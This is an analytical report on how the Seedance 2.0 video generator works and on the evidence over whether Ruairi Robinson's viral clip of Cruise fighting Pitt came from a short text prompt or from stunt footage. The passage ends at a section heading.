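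Video already consists of numbers, but far too many to generate efficiently. A 15-second clip at 24 frames per second and a resolution of 1280 by 720 contains nearly a billion, because each pixel in each frame has three colour values. Seedance 1.0 used an autoencoder, a network that compresses video and can later reconstruct it. It reduced each block of 16 by 16 pixels across four frames from 3,072 numbers to 48, a factor of 64. If Seedance 2.0 compresses video by the same amount, it has to produce only about 16 million numbers for the clip.

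The model starts with random numbers, like static on an old television, and turns them into a video through repeated corrections, a process called diffusion. At each step, the network estimates how the numbers should change to look more like a compressed video that fits the caption, and the system makes part of that change. The early steps generally settle the broad layout, such as two dark figures against a pale sky, and later steps add faces, cloth and cracks in the concrete. The autoencoder then converts the result into pixels.

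The network learns to make these corrections by practising on real clips that engineers have spoiled with noise. Seedance 1.0 used a version called flow matching. In its usual form, each practice example is a mixture:

*noisy clip = (1 − t) × real clip + t × noise*

Here *t* is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the amount of noise. The network has to predict the difference between the noise and the real clip, which gives the direction from one to the other. To generate a new video, the system starts with pure noise at *t* = 1 and follows the predicted direction back to *t* = 0 in steps.

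One prompt gives a different fight on each run because each run starts from different random noise. Results are hit or miss for casual users, who will typically need "another pass or 10", according to an explainer excerpted in RightsTech's *How do AI models generate videos?* (2025). Each pass can be quick. Seedance 1.0 took 41.4 seconds to make a five-second video on an Nvidia L20 processor, after ByteDance had trained it to use fewer correction steps.

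Diffusion models usually form all the frames of a video together rather than one after another, as MIT's *Hybrid AI model crafts smooth, high-quality videos in seconds* explains. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Sora 2 Team*, the makers of Sora 2, a rival generator, say this prevents the loss of quality that builds up when a model works frame by frame.

The network that makes the corrections is a transformer, which chatbots also use. Its main operation, attention, compares different parts of the data and uses the relevant ones to adjust each part. Seedance 1.0 had two kinds of attention layer. One compared areas within a single frame and brought in the tokens from the caption, while the other compared the same region of the picture across the whole clip. If an actor's jaw starts to look different in the third second and the twelfth, these comparisons make the two versions more alike.

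That makes a face more likely to stay the same. None of the published descriptions mentions a 3D model of the actor or the roof, which a traditional effects studio would build so that it could film them from several sides. The consistency comes from learned patterns, and it can fail in a crowded or fast-moving picture. ByteDance also says that a "sparse architecture" makes Seedance 2.0 efficient. The term usually means that a network uses only some of its parts, or makes only some of the possible comparisons, at each step, but the company doesn't specify which it means.

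### Cuts and sound in one run

A single generated clip can contain several shots because some of the training clips did. For Seedance 1.0, ByteDance divided long videos into clips of up to 12 seconds, some of which contained several shots. Each shot had its own caption, and numerical labels marked the order of the shots and captions. The model could therefore learn that at a cut, the whole view changes from one frame to the next, but the people and their clothes stay the same.

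Seedance 2.0 can plan a sequence of shots without instructions, according to ByteDance's paper. A prompt that never mentions the camera may still produce a wide view, a close-up of a fist and a shot over someone's shoulder, all within the 15-second limit. ByteDance's evaluators also observed the slight sway of a handheld camera in shots that followed a character as in a video game.

The sound comes from the same process. *Seedance 1.5 pro* describes a transformer with two branches, connected by a module that passes information between picture and sound while the model generates both. The sound of a punch can therefore match the moment it lands without a sound editor. ByteDance describes Seedance 2.0 as a single system that produces stereo sound and can combine music, background noise and voices.

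The model can also write dialogue. When ByteDance assessed how well Seedance 1.5 pro followed prompts, it allowed the model to fill in missing visual details, improve the story and generate speech, as long as the result kept to the user's main intention. So a user could get an argument about Jeffrey Epstein without writing the lines, though the prompt would presumably have to mention him.

### What the words leave open

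The invented prompt settles very little of what a film crew would have to decide.

| Part of the scene | What the prompt gives | What the system supplies |
|---|---|---|
| People | Two names | Clothes, hair, apparent age, expressions |
| Action | A fight | Each blow and dodge, the pace, the winner |
| Place | A ruined rooftop | The damage, the skyline, the weather |
| Camera | Nothing | Distance, angle, movement |
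| Editing | Nothing | The number of cuts and their timing |
| Light | Nothing | Time of day, shadows, colour |
| Sound | Nothing | Impacts, background noise, music, any speech |

The model fills in most of what the prompt leaves out with patterns from its training footage. Film fights resemble one another, and a model that has processed many of them can produce a typical one. ByteDance's launch post includes a text-to-video example in which two swordsmen face off in a bamboo forest, charge at the same moment and clash, before the scene "cuts abruptly". KinoCheck describes nearly the same sequence in Robinson's first clip, with fists instead of swords. Duels open this way in many films, so a model could easily produce such an opening even if the prompt didn't describe it.

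The swordsmen's prompt is just over a hundred words and specifies the face-off, the charge, the slow motion and the ending. It is good evidence that the model can stage a fight without uploaded footage, but weaker evidence of what it does with a two-line prompt. ByteDance did evaluate whether Seedance 2.0 could turn a vague or brief prompt into something "both coherent and engaging", but the paper includes this criterion in a broader assessment of storytelling and doesn't score it separately.

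The polished look also comes from training. For Seedance 1.0, ByteDance removed clips that were blurred, shaky, badly composed or mostly static. It later trained the model on a smaller collection of high-quality videos, then adjusted it to score higher on motion and beauty, as judged by other models. If Seedance 2.0 was trained similarly, it will tend to produce attractive lighting even when the prompt doesn't mention lighting. The same filters removed explicit violence, but presumably kept bloodless film fights.

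A famous name may be enough to produce a face for much the same reason. Cruise and Pitt have appeared in films, trailers, interviews and press photographs since the 1980s, often alongside text that names them. If enough of that material is in the training data, the network can connect each name with a particular jaw, hairline and way of moving. The name can then replace a very long description, provided no filter blocks it, though an unknown actor's name would probably produce someone else's face.

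This part of the explanation is an inference, because ByteDance has not disclosed Seedance 2.0's training data. The caption categories listed for Seedance 1.0 include people's appearance but not their names. The model could also have learned to connect names with faces from captioned photographs, since ByteDance trained Seedance 1.0 on still images as well as video. A rewriter might help by turning a name into a description, but it is hard to describe one person's face exactly in words.

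### Copying a fight from an uploaded clip

In text-to-video, the word "fight" could describe thousands of different fights. Reference-to-video leaves much less open because the user uploads a clip of a specific one. The Decoder reported that Seedance 2.0 can take the camera work, movements and effects from a reference video and replace the characters. A user could film two people sparring in a car park, then ask for two film stars on a ruined rooftop. The model would keep the blows, their timing and the camera angles from the clip and add new faces and a new setting.

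*seedance-motion*, a community guide on the site skills.sh, recommends this method for all fight scenes. It advises users to upload a film clip, stunt performance or video game sequence with the right style of action and describe the action in one to three sentences. The guide isn't from ByteDance, but it suggests that some users find text alone less reliable for fights. It doesn't show whether Robinson used a reference.

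A user can upload up to twelve files at once, with no more than nine images, three videos and three audio clips. The Decoder gave this total, and so does Adobe's *Generate videos with Seedance* (2026), a help page for its own version of the service. According to the documentation for AI Router, another service that provides access to the model, each reference video must last between 2 and 15 seconds, and all of them together can last no more than 15. One reference video could therefore guide a 15-second fight from beginning to end.

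Seedance 2.5 has much higher limits. It accepts up to 30 reference images, according to the reseller APIYI, and up to ten videos and ten audio clips, according to Cloudflare's documentation.

ByteDance has not explained how Seedance 2.0 combines all these files. Seedance 1.0 compressed an input image, placed it alongside the noisy frames, and marked which frames the model should follow. Seedance 2.0 may handle references similarly, compressing them into numbers that the transformer can compare with the video while generating it.

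Seedance 2.0 generally borrows the movement from a motion reference but reproduces it loosely. In ByteDance's tests, it scored 2.60 out of 3 for carrying out the task but only 2.64 out of 5 for how closely the result matched the reference. The best rival scored 1.97 for closeness.

Editing an uploaded video keeps more of the original. In those tests, Seedance 2.0 scored 3.79 out of 5 for matching the reference and 3.75 for preserving the parts the user hadn't asked to change. ByteDance's evaluation also covered combined tasks, such as replacing a person in a video with someone from a picture. Editing looks like the better method for a user who wants to keep a stunt fight almost blow for blow and change only the men.

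### Test results and weaknesses

ByteDance tested Seedance 2.0 and five other models, including its own Seedance 1.5, on generating video from text, using a benchmark it designed with media professionals. Experts rated subjective qualities such as beauty without knowing which model had made each video, and automated tools measured qualities such as stability. On a scale from 1 to 5, Seedance 2.0 averaged 3.75 for motion, against 3.10 for the runner-up, Kling 3.0 from the Chinese company Kuaishou. Seedance 2.0 also came first for following the prompt, with 3.43, and for matching sound to picture, with 3.75.

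Almost 98 per cent of Seedance 2.0's results scored at least 3 for motion, which ByteDance counts as usable, but only about 10 per cent scored 5. If fights are about as difficult as the average prompt in the test, a single attempt at a rooftop fight would probably produce usable motion but would be unlikely to score 5.

In the image-to-video tests, Seedance 2.0 scored 3.63 for motion in the category for combat with visual effects, and the best rival, Kling 2.6, scored 2.63. The evaluators also noted that Seedance 2.0's combat scenes mixed slow motion with fast action in ways that competitors' did not. These tests started from a picture, so they are only a rough guide to a fight made from text.

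ByteDance has an interest in the results, but its model also came first in an outside comparison. On Arena, a public website, visitors compare two videos from unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. On 8 April 2026, Seedance 2.0 led the text-to-video ranking by 79 points, with 2,702 votes. Under the usual formula for such rankings, viewers would choose it over the second-placed model, Google's Veo 3.1, about 61 per cent of the time.

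The detailed scores suggest that short prompts suit Seedance 2.0 fairly well. In text-to-video prompts about the rhythm of editing, it scored 4.21 for motion but only 3.14 for following the prompt. For special camera shots, the scores were 3.92 and 3.00. The model was better at producing a good-looking sequence than the specific sequence a user had in mind. A prompt that describes only two men fighting on a roof contains few instructions, so the model has less to get wrong.

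ByteDance acknowledges that Seedance 2.0 can slightly distort bodies, produce implausible movement in unusual situations, and add visual noise or distorted sound, any of which could spoil a fight. Lip movements can also go wrong when several people speak, which is more of a risk for a scene like the Epstein clip than for a wordless fight. Seedance 2.0 can make a scene longer by extending an existing video, but it scored 1.93 out of 3 on that task, well below Veo 3.1's 2.78.

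Even with these faults, Seedance 2.0 could turn two lines of text into a 15-second fight between likenesses of famous people, with cuts, blows and music. But the faults would make it much harder to get a particular fight, with specific blows in a set order, unless the user made many attempts or uploaded a clip to guide the model.

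## What has Robinson said since about making it?

Robinson has added very little to the caption on the first clip. His known later remarks about the videos are a sarcastic question to his critics in February and a few quotations in The Times in March, and neither includes the wording of a prompt. The other videos he posted in February and an interview about a different AI project give some indirect evidence of how he works.

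### The reply to critics

Robinson's first known comment after posting came by 13 February, when Tilly reported that he had answered widespread criticism by asking, "should I be killed for typing two lines and pressing a button?" OutlierKit (2026), a software company, quotes a slightly longer version that opens with "Today's question is". That sounds like a post on X, where Robinson had shared the clips, though neither account names the site. OutlierKit also wrote that he "later added" the remark about the "Hollywood is cooked guys", but that remark comes from his caption on the first clip, which he posted before the criticism that prompted his question.

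IBTimes UK described the question as dark humour. The joke only works if the offence sounds tiny, and a full list of reference files, failed attempts and edits would have ruined it. The lack of such a list is therefore little evidence for the literal reading, in which Robinson typed two lines, uploaded nothing, ran the model once and posted the result unedited.

The question suggests that Robinson stood by the two-line claim while people were attacking him. He presumably meant the first clip, because he had captioned that one as a two-line prompt. If he meant both, this is the closest he has come, in his own words, to saying that the Epstein clip had a two-line prompt too.

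The critics Robinson was answering objected to him making the video at all. Aron Peterson instead asked publicly whether the input had also included green-screen footage and pictures of faces. Neither Kotaku nor The A.V. Club's *Great job, Internet!* reported a reply from Robinson.

### The Times interview

The Times appears to be the only outlet that interviewed Robinson about the clips. Its article treats them as one video and quotes him in only four passages. In two of them, he says that he made the video "as a dumb joke" and that it made him think "Oh shit". The other two are about the film industry. The rest is in the reporter's words, including the two-line prompt, the wait of a few minutes and the statement that Robinson "concedes" the clip landed like a warning shot across Hollywood's bows.

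In the article, the "dumb joke" remark refers to the video about Epstein's death, so it is better evidence about that clip than about the first one. The remark also fits that clip better, because the absurd dialogue is the joke, whereas the humour of the first clip is mostly in the caption.

"Oh shit" comes between the description of what the model produced and the account of the clip spreading on X, so Robinson seems to have been recalling the moment he first saw the result. If so, the quality surprised him, which counts slightly against a long and carefully planned production, since someone who had assembled the fight shot by shot would have had a fair idea of how it would look. But he could have been just as surprised on a tenth attempt, or by how well the model had followed an uploaded video. He was also speaking about a month later, when he knew how strongly other people had reacted.

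The claim that the video arrived within minutes is plausible, because ByteDance's first Seedance model could make five seconds of video in under a minute. Robinson may have told the reporter this timing, but his only direct quotation mentioning minutes is about generating water for a Marvel film, so the reporter could have taken the figure from that remark. Either way, a few minutes would cover only the run that produced the video, not any earlier attempts or later editing.

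The Times paraphrased Robinson as saying that he wanted to give the industry a jolt, not write cinema's obituary. That is a more serious motive than a dumb joke, though he could have had both, since people often make jokes to provoke a reaction. The serious motive may be partly hindsight, because the caption on the first clip ended with "idk", which would be odd in a warning.

He argued that many people in the industry had been refusing to face a change that was "clearly on the way". He gave the example of a Marvel film and asked "why spend seven months running complex simulations for water or a tidal wave" if a prompt could produce something comparable in minutes.

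In a conventional water simulation, effects artists set up the water and whatever it will hit, and software calculates how the water moves in each frame. The artists then add light, foam and spray. If the director wants the wave to break a second earlier, the artists may have to rerun much of the simulation. A video generator skips the physical calculation and produces video that resembles footage of waves.

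In *How Ruairi Robinson used AI to dance with death*, an interview with the advertising and film magazine shots, Robinson said he had spent two years on the visual effects for his short film *ICE* and called the experience "torture". Each of his shorts typically needed a year or two of effects work.

The word "comparable" is the weak point in his argument. A studio usually needs a particular wave that hits a particular building and matches the live-action shots on either side. In ByteDance's own tests, Seedance 2.0 was better at producing attractive motion than at following instructions. According to AI For Humans (2026), a newsletter about AI tools, the model's output was also only 720p, which is less than a third as wide as a 4K cinema picture. So in February his argument was much stronger for a brief background shot than for the main wave in a disaster scene.

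The tidal wave example also involves nobody's likeness, so it avoids the main complaint about Robinson's own videos, which used the faces of two living actors and, in the Epstein clip, their voices. The Times mentioned the fear that AI could copy actors without permission, but none of Robinson's quoted remarks address it.

### Zombies, robots and other variants

Robinson kept making versions of the fight. ARY News wrote on 12 February that the first few kept the desolate setting and core fight choreography but changed "character details", which could mean costumes, faces or both.

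The claim about the setting is fairly well supported, since Stenzel also found the locations of the first clip and the Epstein clip similar. The claim about the choreography has less support because the two fights seem to end differently. They could still share some earlier blows, but no other report compares the fights, and neither of Robinson's captions describes them. ARY News may have meant only that two men trade punches on a ruin in each version.

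Later variants added new opponents. RTÉ wrote on 19 February that Robinson had pitted Cruise and Pitt against "zombie ninjas and robots". Five days later, Pulliam-Moore described a series starring Cruise, who fights Pitt, humanoid robots and zombies. The accounts differ on whether Pitt is Cruise's ally or opponent. The writers may have watched different videos, or RTÉ may have summarised the series loosely.

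Robinson must have run the model at least once for each variant. He also worked quickly, since several were online within about two days of the first clip. He seems to have been testing the model by keeping a basic idea and changing one or two things. The variants don't show how many attempts he needed for the first clip, and he may not have posted the videos in the order he made them.

Robinson could have kept the setting in several ways. The simplest would be to reuse most of the prompt and change the opponent or add an argument. Each run would then produce a new ruin of roughly the same kind, which fits Stenzel's description. An identical ruin would suggest that he had uploaded a picture or video as a guide, and identical blows would point more strongly to a video, possibly the first clip.

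RTÉ presented the variants as showing how simple the tool is, with new scenes appearing "in an instant". This was the writer's impression, not something Robinson said.

### How Robinson made another AI video

Robinson gave *shots* a much fuller account of his music video for *The Blue Stone*, a track by the electronic musician Steve Moore. The interview probably predates Seedance 2.0, because he complained that there was no way to keep a character identical from shot to shot, something that model does well. The interview isn't about the Cruise and Pitt clips, but it shows how he works when he uses AI seriously.

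The video updates the danse macabre, a medieval allegory in which skeletons lead the living to their graves. Robinson started with an idea for an image of a dancing skeletal jester, worked out the beginning and ending, and then filled in the middle. He worked without a script, storyboard or treatment (the written outline directors normally use to pitch a video). He generated multiple results from many text prompts, running several sessions at once in different browser tabs. He saved the good shots and rewrote the prompts when he didn't get what he wanted.

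He then edited the footage, did some effects work and adjusted the colour in DaVinci Resolve, a professional editing program. He used another tool, Filmbox, to add grain and halation, the soft glow around bright areas on photographic film. Both effects make digital pictures look more like film, and they could have made the Cruise and Pitt fight more convincing if he used them there.

Robinson may not have done the same for the fight clip. A music video needs many separate shots, but a single run could have been enough for the fight, and he had little reason to spend hours on colour and grain for something he regarded as a joke. The most likely similarity to his work on *The Blue Stone* is that he generated several versions and kept the best, since that takes little effort.

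After describing the prompts, tabs and edits, Robinson told shots, "I almost feel guilty for how easy this was." It was easy compared with two years of effects work, and a person with that background might sum up an afternoon of attempts as two lines and a button without meaning to mislead anyone. But the caption's claim about the length of the prompt is more specific than a loose summary.

His worry about the industry also seems to predate the viral clips. He told shots that he would much rather shoot live action, was concerned about what AI meant for it, and found the technology exciting and scary. People on Twitter had already insulted him for posting AI work, though he thought the hostility had eased over the previous five months.

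### How he could have got access

Robinson has not explained how he got access to Seedance 2.0 from Los Angeles before its international release. The newsletter AI For Humans reported that ByteDance had limited the model to certain Chinese accounts, but that it had also been available for a time on an online playground run by BytePlus, ByteDance's business-services arm. Its writer used the model there and couldn't tell whether ByteDance had left the playground open by mistake or on purpose. Robinson could have done the same, or used someone else's Chinese account.

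ByteDance could also have invited Robinson to use the model, though none of the coverage names him as a tester or partner. According to IBTimes UK, the company said that film and television experts had helped test the model before launch, and a creative partner programme was reportedly about to open. As an Oscar-nominated effects director, he would have been an obvious candidate for either, but the playground meant that someone outside China didn't need an invitation. Whether he had one matters because a partner would have had a reason to make the model look good.

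IBTimes UK reported that TikTok said it had suspended users' ability to upload images of real people to the tool. This implies that at least some users could do so earlier, and Robinson may have made the first clip while that was still possible.

### What Robinson has disclosed

In the table, "stated" means Robinson said it himself about that clip. "Implied" means his joke about pressing a button, or the paraphrase in The Times, suggests it. The entries based on The Times are under the Epstein clip because the article describes that video, although its mention of a two-line prompt may come from the caption on the first clip.

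| Production fact | First clip | Epstein clip |
|---|---|---|
| Generator | Stated: Seedance 2.0 | Implied: Seedance 2.0 |
| Length of the prompt | Stated: two lines | Implied: two lines |
| Wording of the prompt | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Uploaded pictures, video or audio | Implied: none | Undisclosed |
| Number of attempts | Implied: one | Undisclosed |
| Time the model took | Undisclosed | Implied: minutes |
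| Means of access | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Editing or retouching | Implied: none | Undisclosed |
| Author of the dialogue | No dialogue reported | Undisclosed |
| Sound added afterwards | Implied: none | Undisclosed |

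## Was footage of stunt performers used?

Stunt footage may have guided the fight, but the public evidence doesn't establish this. Aron Peterson, who has worked in film production, visual effects and software, made the claim on his website, Shokunin Studio, on 18 February 2026, about a week after Robinson posted the first clip. He wrote that he had found green-screen footage of two stuntmen performing the same fight. If he is right, real performers supplied the movements, and Seedance 2.0 added Cruise's and Pitt's faces and the ruined setting.

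Peterson quoted the caption about a two-line prompt, so he was writing about the first clip. The published extracts from his post don't mention the Epstein clip.

### Peterson's case

Peterson became suspicious because the fight lacked the errors he expected from AI video and had seen in other Seedance demos. According to Redmond, who covered the post for the entertainment site Pajiba, Peterson was "pretty sure" the clip was an ordinary video-to-video job that used pictures of Cruise and Pitt to guide the faces.

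Peterson saw the clip's handheld shake and its pulled or missed punches as evidence that footage of stunt performers was used. He said AI generators are very bad at imitating that kind of shake, and he thought only real performers would need to pull or miss their punches.

Peterson then looked at Seedance's website and, by his own account, found the two stuntmen in 10 seconds. The site had used their fight in a different demo, with a prompt that turned it into an anime-style scene. He lined up the green-screen footage with Robinson's clip in a video he posted on YouTube.

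He inferred that someone had filmed the stuntmen from several angles, generated a separate clip for each angle and joined the results "for marketing". He hedged this claim, writing that the evidence "appears to show" it. He also asked Robinson and Seedance whether the input had been only a two-line prompt or "2 lines, green screen video footage, and face references too".

Robinson may have typed two lines, but the question is what he uploaded with them. If Peterson's suspicions were correct, the caption left out the most important input.

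Peterson was less careful when he doubted that "two prompts and thirty seconds" could produce a fight shown from several angles. Robinson had mentioned one two-line prompt and had not said how long the model took.

### How the press reported it

The claim became stronger as other writers repeated it. Kotaku concluded that the clip was "probably just face replacement and background creation" over existing footage. Its article ended with a comment from the television writer David Slack, who had called the clip "a con" on Bluesky. Redmond wrote on 20 February that Seedance had "faked the results to build up hype". Peterson had not said this in the passages that Redmond quoted.

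The A.V. Club's *Hollywood uncooked as viral Cruise vs. Pitt video* called the clip an apparent "con-job". Its writer had guessed in an earlier article that the fight was human choreography with a digital skin, and took Peterson's post as confirmation. To check the claim, The A.V. Club looked for the stunt footage on Seedance's site. It found none, and every link to more examples led to an error page, but it thought the reference videos might be behind a paywall.

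These three articles all rely on Peterson's post, so they count as one source. The A.V. Club found the side-by-side video convincing and Redmond called it "damning", but neither said which blows matched or how closely. None of the three included a reply from Robinson or ByteDance.

Other coverage continued to repeat the original account of the clip. On 19 February, the day after Peterson's post, RTÉ wrote that a text prompt had generated the footage, though it had embedded the Epstein clip. Barmack still credited Seedance 2 on 25 February, and later in the year the Miami Herald's *China-backed AI tool behind fake Brad Pitt fight making Hollywood inroads* called the fight AI-generated. The last two descriptions don't contradict Peterson, since a clip guided by stunt footage would also be AI-generated.

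### Camera shake, missed punches and cuts

Peterson's argument about the camera was probably sound for older generators. In ByteDance's tests, reported in *Seedance 2.0*, the previous model, Seedance 1.5, averaged 2.31 out of 5 for motion on text-to-video prompts that asked for advanced camera movement, and Seedance 2.0 scored 3.77. The handheld sway that the evaluators saw was also new to this version, but they saw it in videos that started from a picture, so it doesn't prove that the model can do the same in a fight made from text.

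Some of the results favour Peterson. When the videos started from a picture, Seedance 2.0 scored just 2.71 for motion with advanced camera movement, no better than Kling 3.0. ByteDance acknowledged that every model had room to improve in this area. Convincing camera work was therefore possible in February, but users could not rely on getting it.

It is also unclear from the coverage whether the green-screen footage has any handheld shake. If the camera filming the stuntmen was on a tripod, the shake in Robinson's clip must have come from the model or from later editing, and Peterson's argument about the camera would be wrong even if he were right about the stuntmen.

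Missed punches are even weaker evidence that footage of stunt performers was used. Peterson argued that every hit should be clearly visible in a purely AI-generated fight, but a model trained on film fights would reproduce their staged misses along with the actors' reactions. ByteDance hasn't disclosed its training data, but it very likely includes film fights.

The model could also generate missed punches by accident. Seedance 2.0 scored 3.46 for motion in text-to-video prompts about physical feedback, a little below its average across all prompts. This category appears to cover how things react to contact. A generator that is slightly worse at contact will sometimes show a fist stopping short or a reaction starting too early.

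No Film School noticed the pulled punches several days before Peterson published his post but, unlike him, didn't take them as a sign that stuntmen had been involved. The observation is probably accurate, since two critics made it independently.

Contrary to Peterson's claim, Robinson didn't need to join separate clips to show the fight from several camera angles. As ByteDance advertised, Seedance 2.0 can generate several shots in one run. Even if Robinson had used stunt footage, one run could have been enough, because a user could upload a fight that an editor had already cut together.

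The movement across cuts might still indicate whether footage of stunt performers was used. When several cameras film one performance, an arm that is halfway through a swing before a cut can be in the same position after it. A model that generates each view without such footage may repeat or skip part of the swing. Reviewers complained about the number of edits in the first clip but didn't report checking the movement across them.

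Peterson's remaining point was that the clip lacked the usual errors. This deserves some weight, because he found errors even in Seedance's demos, and companies choose their best results for demos. But Robinson could also choose what to post, and two men in plain black clothes with no crowd behind them are fairly easy to generate. No Film School also saw something slightly unnatural in the figures, so the clip may not have been as free of errors as Peterson thought.

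### Does the choreography match?

The comparison with the green-screen fight is by far Peterson's best evidence. If the same blows come in the same order with the same timing, the match is probably not a coincidence.

If a fight consists of eight moves, and each is equally likely to be a punch, a kick, a duck, a block or a throw, the chance that a second, unrelated fight has the same sequence is one in 5⁸, or one in 390,625. Chance matches are likelier in real film fights, which are more predictable because a duck tends to follow a swing and a big kick tends to come last. But if the footwork, pauses and camera angles also matched, coincidence would be very hard to believe.

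A general resemblance would be much weaker evidence, because many fights could fit mxdwn's outline of the first clip, including the closing kick, without one having copied another.

The comparison is harder to judge because Seedance 2.0 tends to follow a motion reference loosely but keeps much more of a video it edits. A nearly exact match would therefore suggest that someone had edited the stunt footage, replacing the men and the background. A loose match could mean that the footage had guided the movement, or that both fights followed the same film conventions.

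It is also unclear which website Peterson and The A.V. Club each visited. ByteDance's launch post doesn't describe a demo of a green-screen fight. The A.V. Club described a page of "inspiration" examples that showed sexualised AI women next to smiling AI children. ByteDance also offered the model through services such as Doubao and Jimeng, and resellers had their own sites. If Peterson found the footage on one site and The A.V. Club searched another, that would explain why the search failed but leave open whether ByteDance had anything to do with the footage.

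The articles about Peterson's post don't give the date the website published the footage. Robinson could have used the website's copy only if it was online before he made the clip, though someone could have given him the footage privately.

The "stuntmen" may not be real people. ByteDance stated in its launch post that the people used as references in the post's demos were either AI-generated or properly licensed. That statement doesn't cover the demo Peterson found, but it shows that reference videos can include AI-generated people. Still, two men fighting in front of a green screen are probably stunt performers, since that is an ordinary way to prepare such a scene.

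Green-screen footage on an AI video site is also not suspicious in itself. Dreamina's *Seedance 2.5 green screen reference AI video generator*, a promotional page from ByteDance's creative platform, encourages users to upload such footage. One sample prompt for the newer model is to "follow the movement and relative positions" in the user's green-screen video and build a realistic scene around them. Peterson's discovery shows that the method was available for Seedance, which ByteDance had never hidden. Whether Robinson used it depends on how well the green-screen footage matches his clip.

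### Did Robinson make the clip himself?

Peterson's words "for marketing" imply that the clip was an advertisement. No Film School's statement that the clip "originated from a Chinese company" could also mean that the company made it. But the site later argued that Cruise and Pitt couldn't easily sue because the clip came from a Chinese company, whereas an American company would have been breaking the law. The writer seems to have been treating the company that owns the generator as the maker of everything generated with it.

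Other coverage also blurred the difference. Barmack called the fight "ByteDance's AI reconnaissance strike", although Robinson had posted it. Deccan Herald credited its copy of the Epstein clip to an X account called China Pulse, which had posted only that "someone" had tested the new model. A reader who saw that copy first could easily have thought the video came from China.

The Epstein clip would be a strange way for ByteDance to court Hollywood, because a company trying to win over the industry is unlikely to have two of its biggest stars argue about the murder of a sex offender. ByteDance also left the Cruise and Pitt fight out of its launch post. The company did have a reason to want Hollywood's attention. The Miami Herald reported that it kept courting film-makers after the dispute and launched Seedance in America that spring at an event in Santa Monica.

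Robinson's variants are further evidence that he made the videos himself. ARY News had reported several by 12 February, which suggests that he had direct access to the model rather than just one finished file. He could have had that access as an invited tester, so the variants don't rule out a connection with ByteDance.

A match with the stunt footage wouldn't by itself prove Redmond's claim that Seedance faked the results. If the footage was on a public website, Robinson could have downloaded it without ByteDance's help. There would also have to be separate evidence that the company took part.

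No Film School also wrote that the clip was fully generated and not a deepfake "in the traditional sense of pasting faces onto stuntmen". Peterson could still be right, because Robinson could have used stunt footage without pasting a face onto anyone. A traditional face swap keeps the original film and replaces only the face, whereas Seedance 2.0 generates a new picture even when it follows an uploaded video. ByteDance's evaluators found that edits sometimes changed parts of the picture that the user had wanted to keep, which would be odd if the model simply pasted a face onto the old footage. No Film School did not explain how it knew that the clip was fully generated, so its statement adds little to Robinson's caption.

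### Four ways to make the fight

The table compares four explanations with what reviewers have reported. Robinson could have combined some of these methods, and Peterson's theory combines the last three.

| Explanation | Expected in the first clip | Expected in the variants | Reported so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text alone | A conventional fight that copies no particular footage | Similar ruins, different blows | Similar locations; apparently different endings in the first clip and the Epstein clip |
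| Text with face images | Faces close to particular photographs | The same hair and apparent age each time, different blows | Strong likenesses, but no comparison with photographs |
| Text with stunt video | The blows and timing of the stunt footage | The same blows with other characters or settings | Peterson's match; shared choreography, according to ARY News |
| Several generations edited together | Small changes in light, clothes or concrete at the cuts | A mixture of old and new shots, at any length | Many cuts, but no reports of such changes |

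Apart from Peterson's comparison, the best support for stunt video is an ARY News report that the variants kept the core choreography but changed the camera angles. The report appeared six days before Peterson's post, so his theory can't have influenced it. A text prompt alone would be unlikely to produce such variants, because each run generates a new fight. Footage of one performance from several angles would explain them well.

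However, that report is vague, and the variants' different endings are evidence against it. Even if the blows were the same, Robinson could have used his first clip to guide the later ones, so shared choreography would not show that any of them was based on footage of a stunt performer.

The use of face images is harder to detect. ByteDance restricted uploads of real people's portraits, though the restriction may not have worked at first. Even an uploaded photograph doesn't guarantee a perfect likeness, since videos that took a person's appearance from an image scored 3.18 out of 5 for closeness to the reference. The strong likenesses in the first clip could have come from a photograph, or from the model's training on images of the two actors, who are among the most photographed men in the world. To tell which, someone would have to find a photograph whose hair, expression and lighting match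 the clip.

The length of the first clip is some evidence that it wasn't edited together from several generations. It lasts 15 seconds, the model's limit, and then stops abruptly, as a single generation might. An editor joining several generations could have made the fight shorter or longer, and would probably have given it a proper ending. Reporters may have rounded the length, so this isn't conclusive.

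The music is weak evidence for the same conclusion. Clips from separate runs would each have their own soundtrack, and the music would probably change at the joins unless Robinson replaced it. Reviewers mentioned haunting music in the first clip but no sudden changes.

A text prompt alone is the explanation that requires the fewest assumptions, and Seedance 2.0 was capable of producing the fight from one. In ByteDance's text-to-video tests, the model scored 3.79 for motion on intense sports, probably the closest category to a fistfight, compared with 2.00 for Seedance 1.5 and 2.86 for the best rival. People used to those older models had good reason to think the fight was too good to have come from a text prompt. The conventional opening, missed punches and vague setting are all things a model might produce when the prompt gives few details.

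Based on the published evidence, Robinson is more likely to have used text alone or text with face images than stunt video, but not by enough to dismiss Peterson's claim. Peterson's case depends almost entirely on how closely the two fights match in his comparison video. If they match blow for blow and the stunt footage is older than Robinson's post, stunt video becomes by far the best explanation.

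## Could the clip be made again as a test?

Anyone with a few dollars could test whether Seedance 2.0 can turn a two-line prompt into a convincing fight. Repeating the first clip exactly would be much harder, because Robinson hasn't published the prompt, ByteDance has changed the service since February, and filters may now reject a prompt that names Cruise and Pitt. But a fight between two invented men would test most of what Aron Peterson doubted, because his suspicions were mainly about the movement and the camera work.

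### Conditions for a fair test

The tester would need Robinson's exact words, because even a small change matters in a prompt this short. With only "two men fight on a roof," the model would determine how the fight is filmed. Adding "handheld camera, near misses" would specify two of the things that made Peterson suspicious. The tester would also have to run the prompt without uploading anything.

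The test would need the same model Robinson used, and the name "Seedance 2.0" doesn't identify it precisely enough, because ByteDance was already changing the service around the day he posted. TechNode's *ByteDance suspends Seedance 2.0 feature that turns facial photos into personal voices* (2026), published on 10 February, reports that the feature was suspended after the founder of a Chinese tech media outlet uploaded a photograph of his face and got back a near copy of his voice. Losing that feature wouldn't affect a wordless fight, but it could affect a repeat of the Epstein clip, in which both figures speak. ByteDance may also have changed the language model that probably expands short prompts, in which case the same two lines would now give the video model a different caption.

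The tester should keep every result, including bad clips and any refused prompts, because a model that makes one good fight in 50 attempts is far less reliable than one that makes 40. It would also help to decide beforehand what counts as a good fight, since the tester's standards may slip after many attempts.

The test would be far stronger with the seed, a number that sets the random noise a run starts from. Adobe lets users of its version of Seedance 2.0 enter a seed to get similar results from several runs. If someone still has the seed, prompt and settings for the first clip, the February model should produce nearly the same video from them. Without the seed, the same prompt and settings would produce a different fight.

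### Fights that other people have made

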